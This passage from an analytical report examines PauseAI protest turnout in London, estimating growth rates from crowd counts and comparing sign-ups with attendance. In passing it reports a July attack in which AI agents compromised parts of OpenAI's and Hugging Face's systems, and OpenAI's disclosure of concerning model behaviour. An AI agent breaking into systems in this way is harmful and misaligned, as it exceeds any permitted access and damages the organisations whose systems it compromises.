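Choosing between steady and accelerating growth requires a better count. PauseAI's share of turnout had been doubling every six to eight months between June 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, 150 people would have become 320 to 410 by 21 November. A crowd below that range would mean growth had slowed, and one above it would mean growth had accelerated. If there were 200 marchers, the doubling time since February was 21 months, but if there were 1,000, it was just over three months. A count of "hundreds" is consistent with either steady or accelerating growth. The TASS figure would show acceleration even if it was a quarter too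 high, but it is one correspondent's estimate of a large crowd.

Sudden news might also explain a large crowd in November. Miller told Foot in September that PauseAI UK had grown "pretty steadily over the last three years", on an exponential curve, and that the week after Coxon's warning had completely changed things. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Yeni Şafak also links the November march to the year's incidents, including the July attack in which AI agents compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. If such events caused turnout to jump, the increase was a break from the earlier trend rather than an acceleration of it, and a single jump doesn't provide a growth rate for predicting turnout at the next protest.

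The jump in turnout was much smaller than the jump in sign-ups. If at least 20,000 people signed up, as "tens of thousands" implies, even a march of 1,000 made up entirely of newcomers would have drawn no more than 5% of them. This is far below the show-up rates for PauseAI's earlier events, but people who sign up to a campaign haven't necessarily registered for a march, and the new supporters may live all over the country.

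A small protest in San Francisco, held just after alarming news about AI, again suggests that turnout depends on more than concern. Stop the AI Race marched there on 17 September, two days after PauseAI UK's Downing Street protest. Africanews notes that OpenAI had just disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, but Torrez reported only about two dozen protesters that weekday morning.

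Turnout at the group's three Saturday marches was flat by the test used here, because counting error could account for all the differences between them. But if the highest estimate for July, 400, is right, turnout doubled and then fell by more than half within four months.

Protests on other issues have also grown and shrunk this quickly. Someone who took part in campaigns over internet freedom and a German railway station recalled that the demonstrations were big from the start, grew a little for about a month and then shrank. That is one person's memory of very different causes, but if pause protests behave the same way, a large march soon after alarming news could be a temporary peak. A count of London's next march at a quieter time would show whether the people who joined in the autumn of 2026 had stayed.
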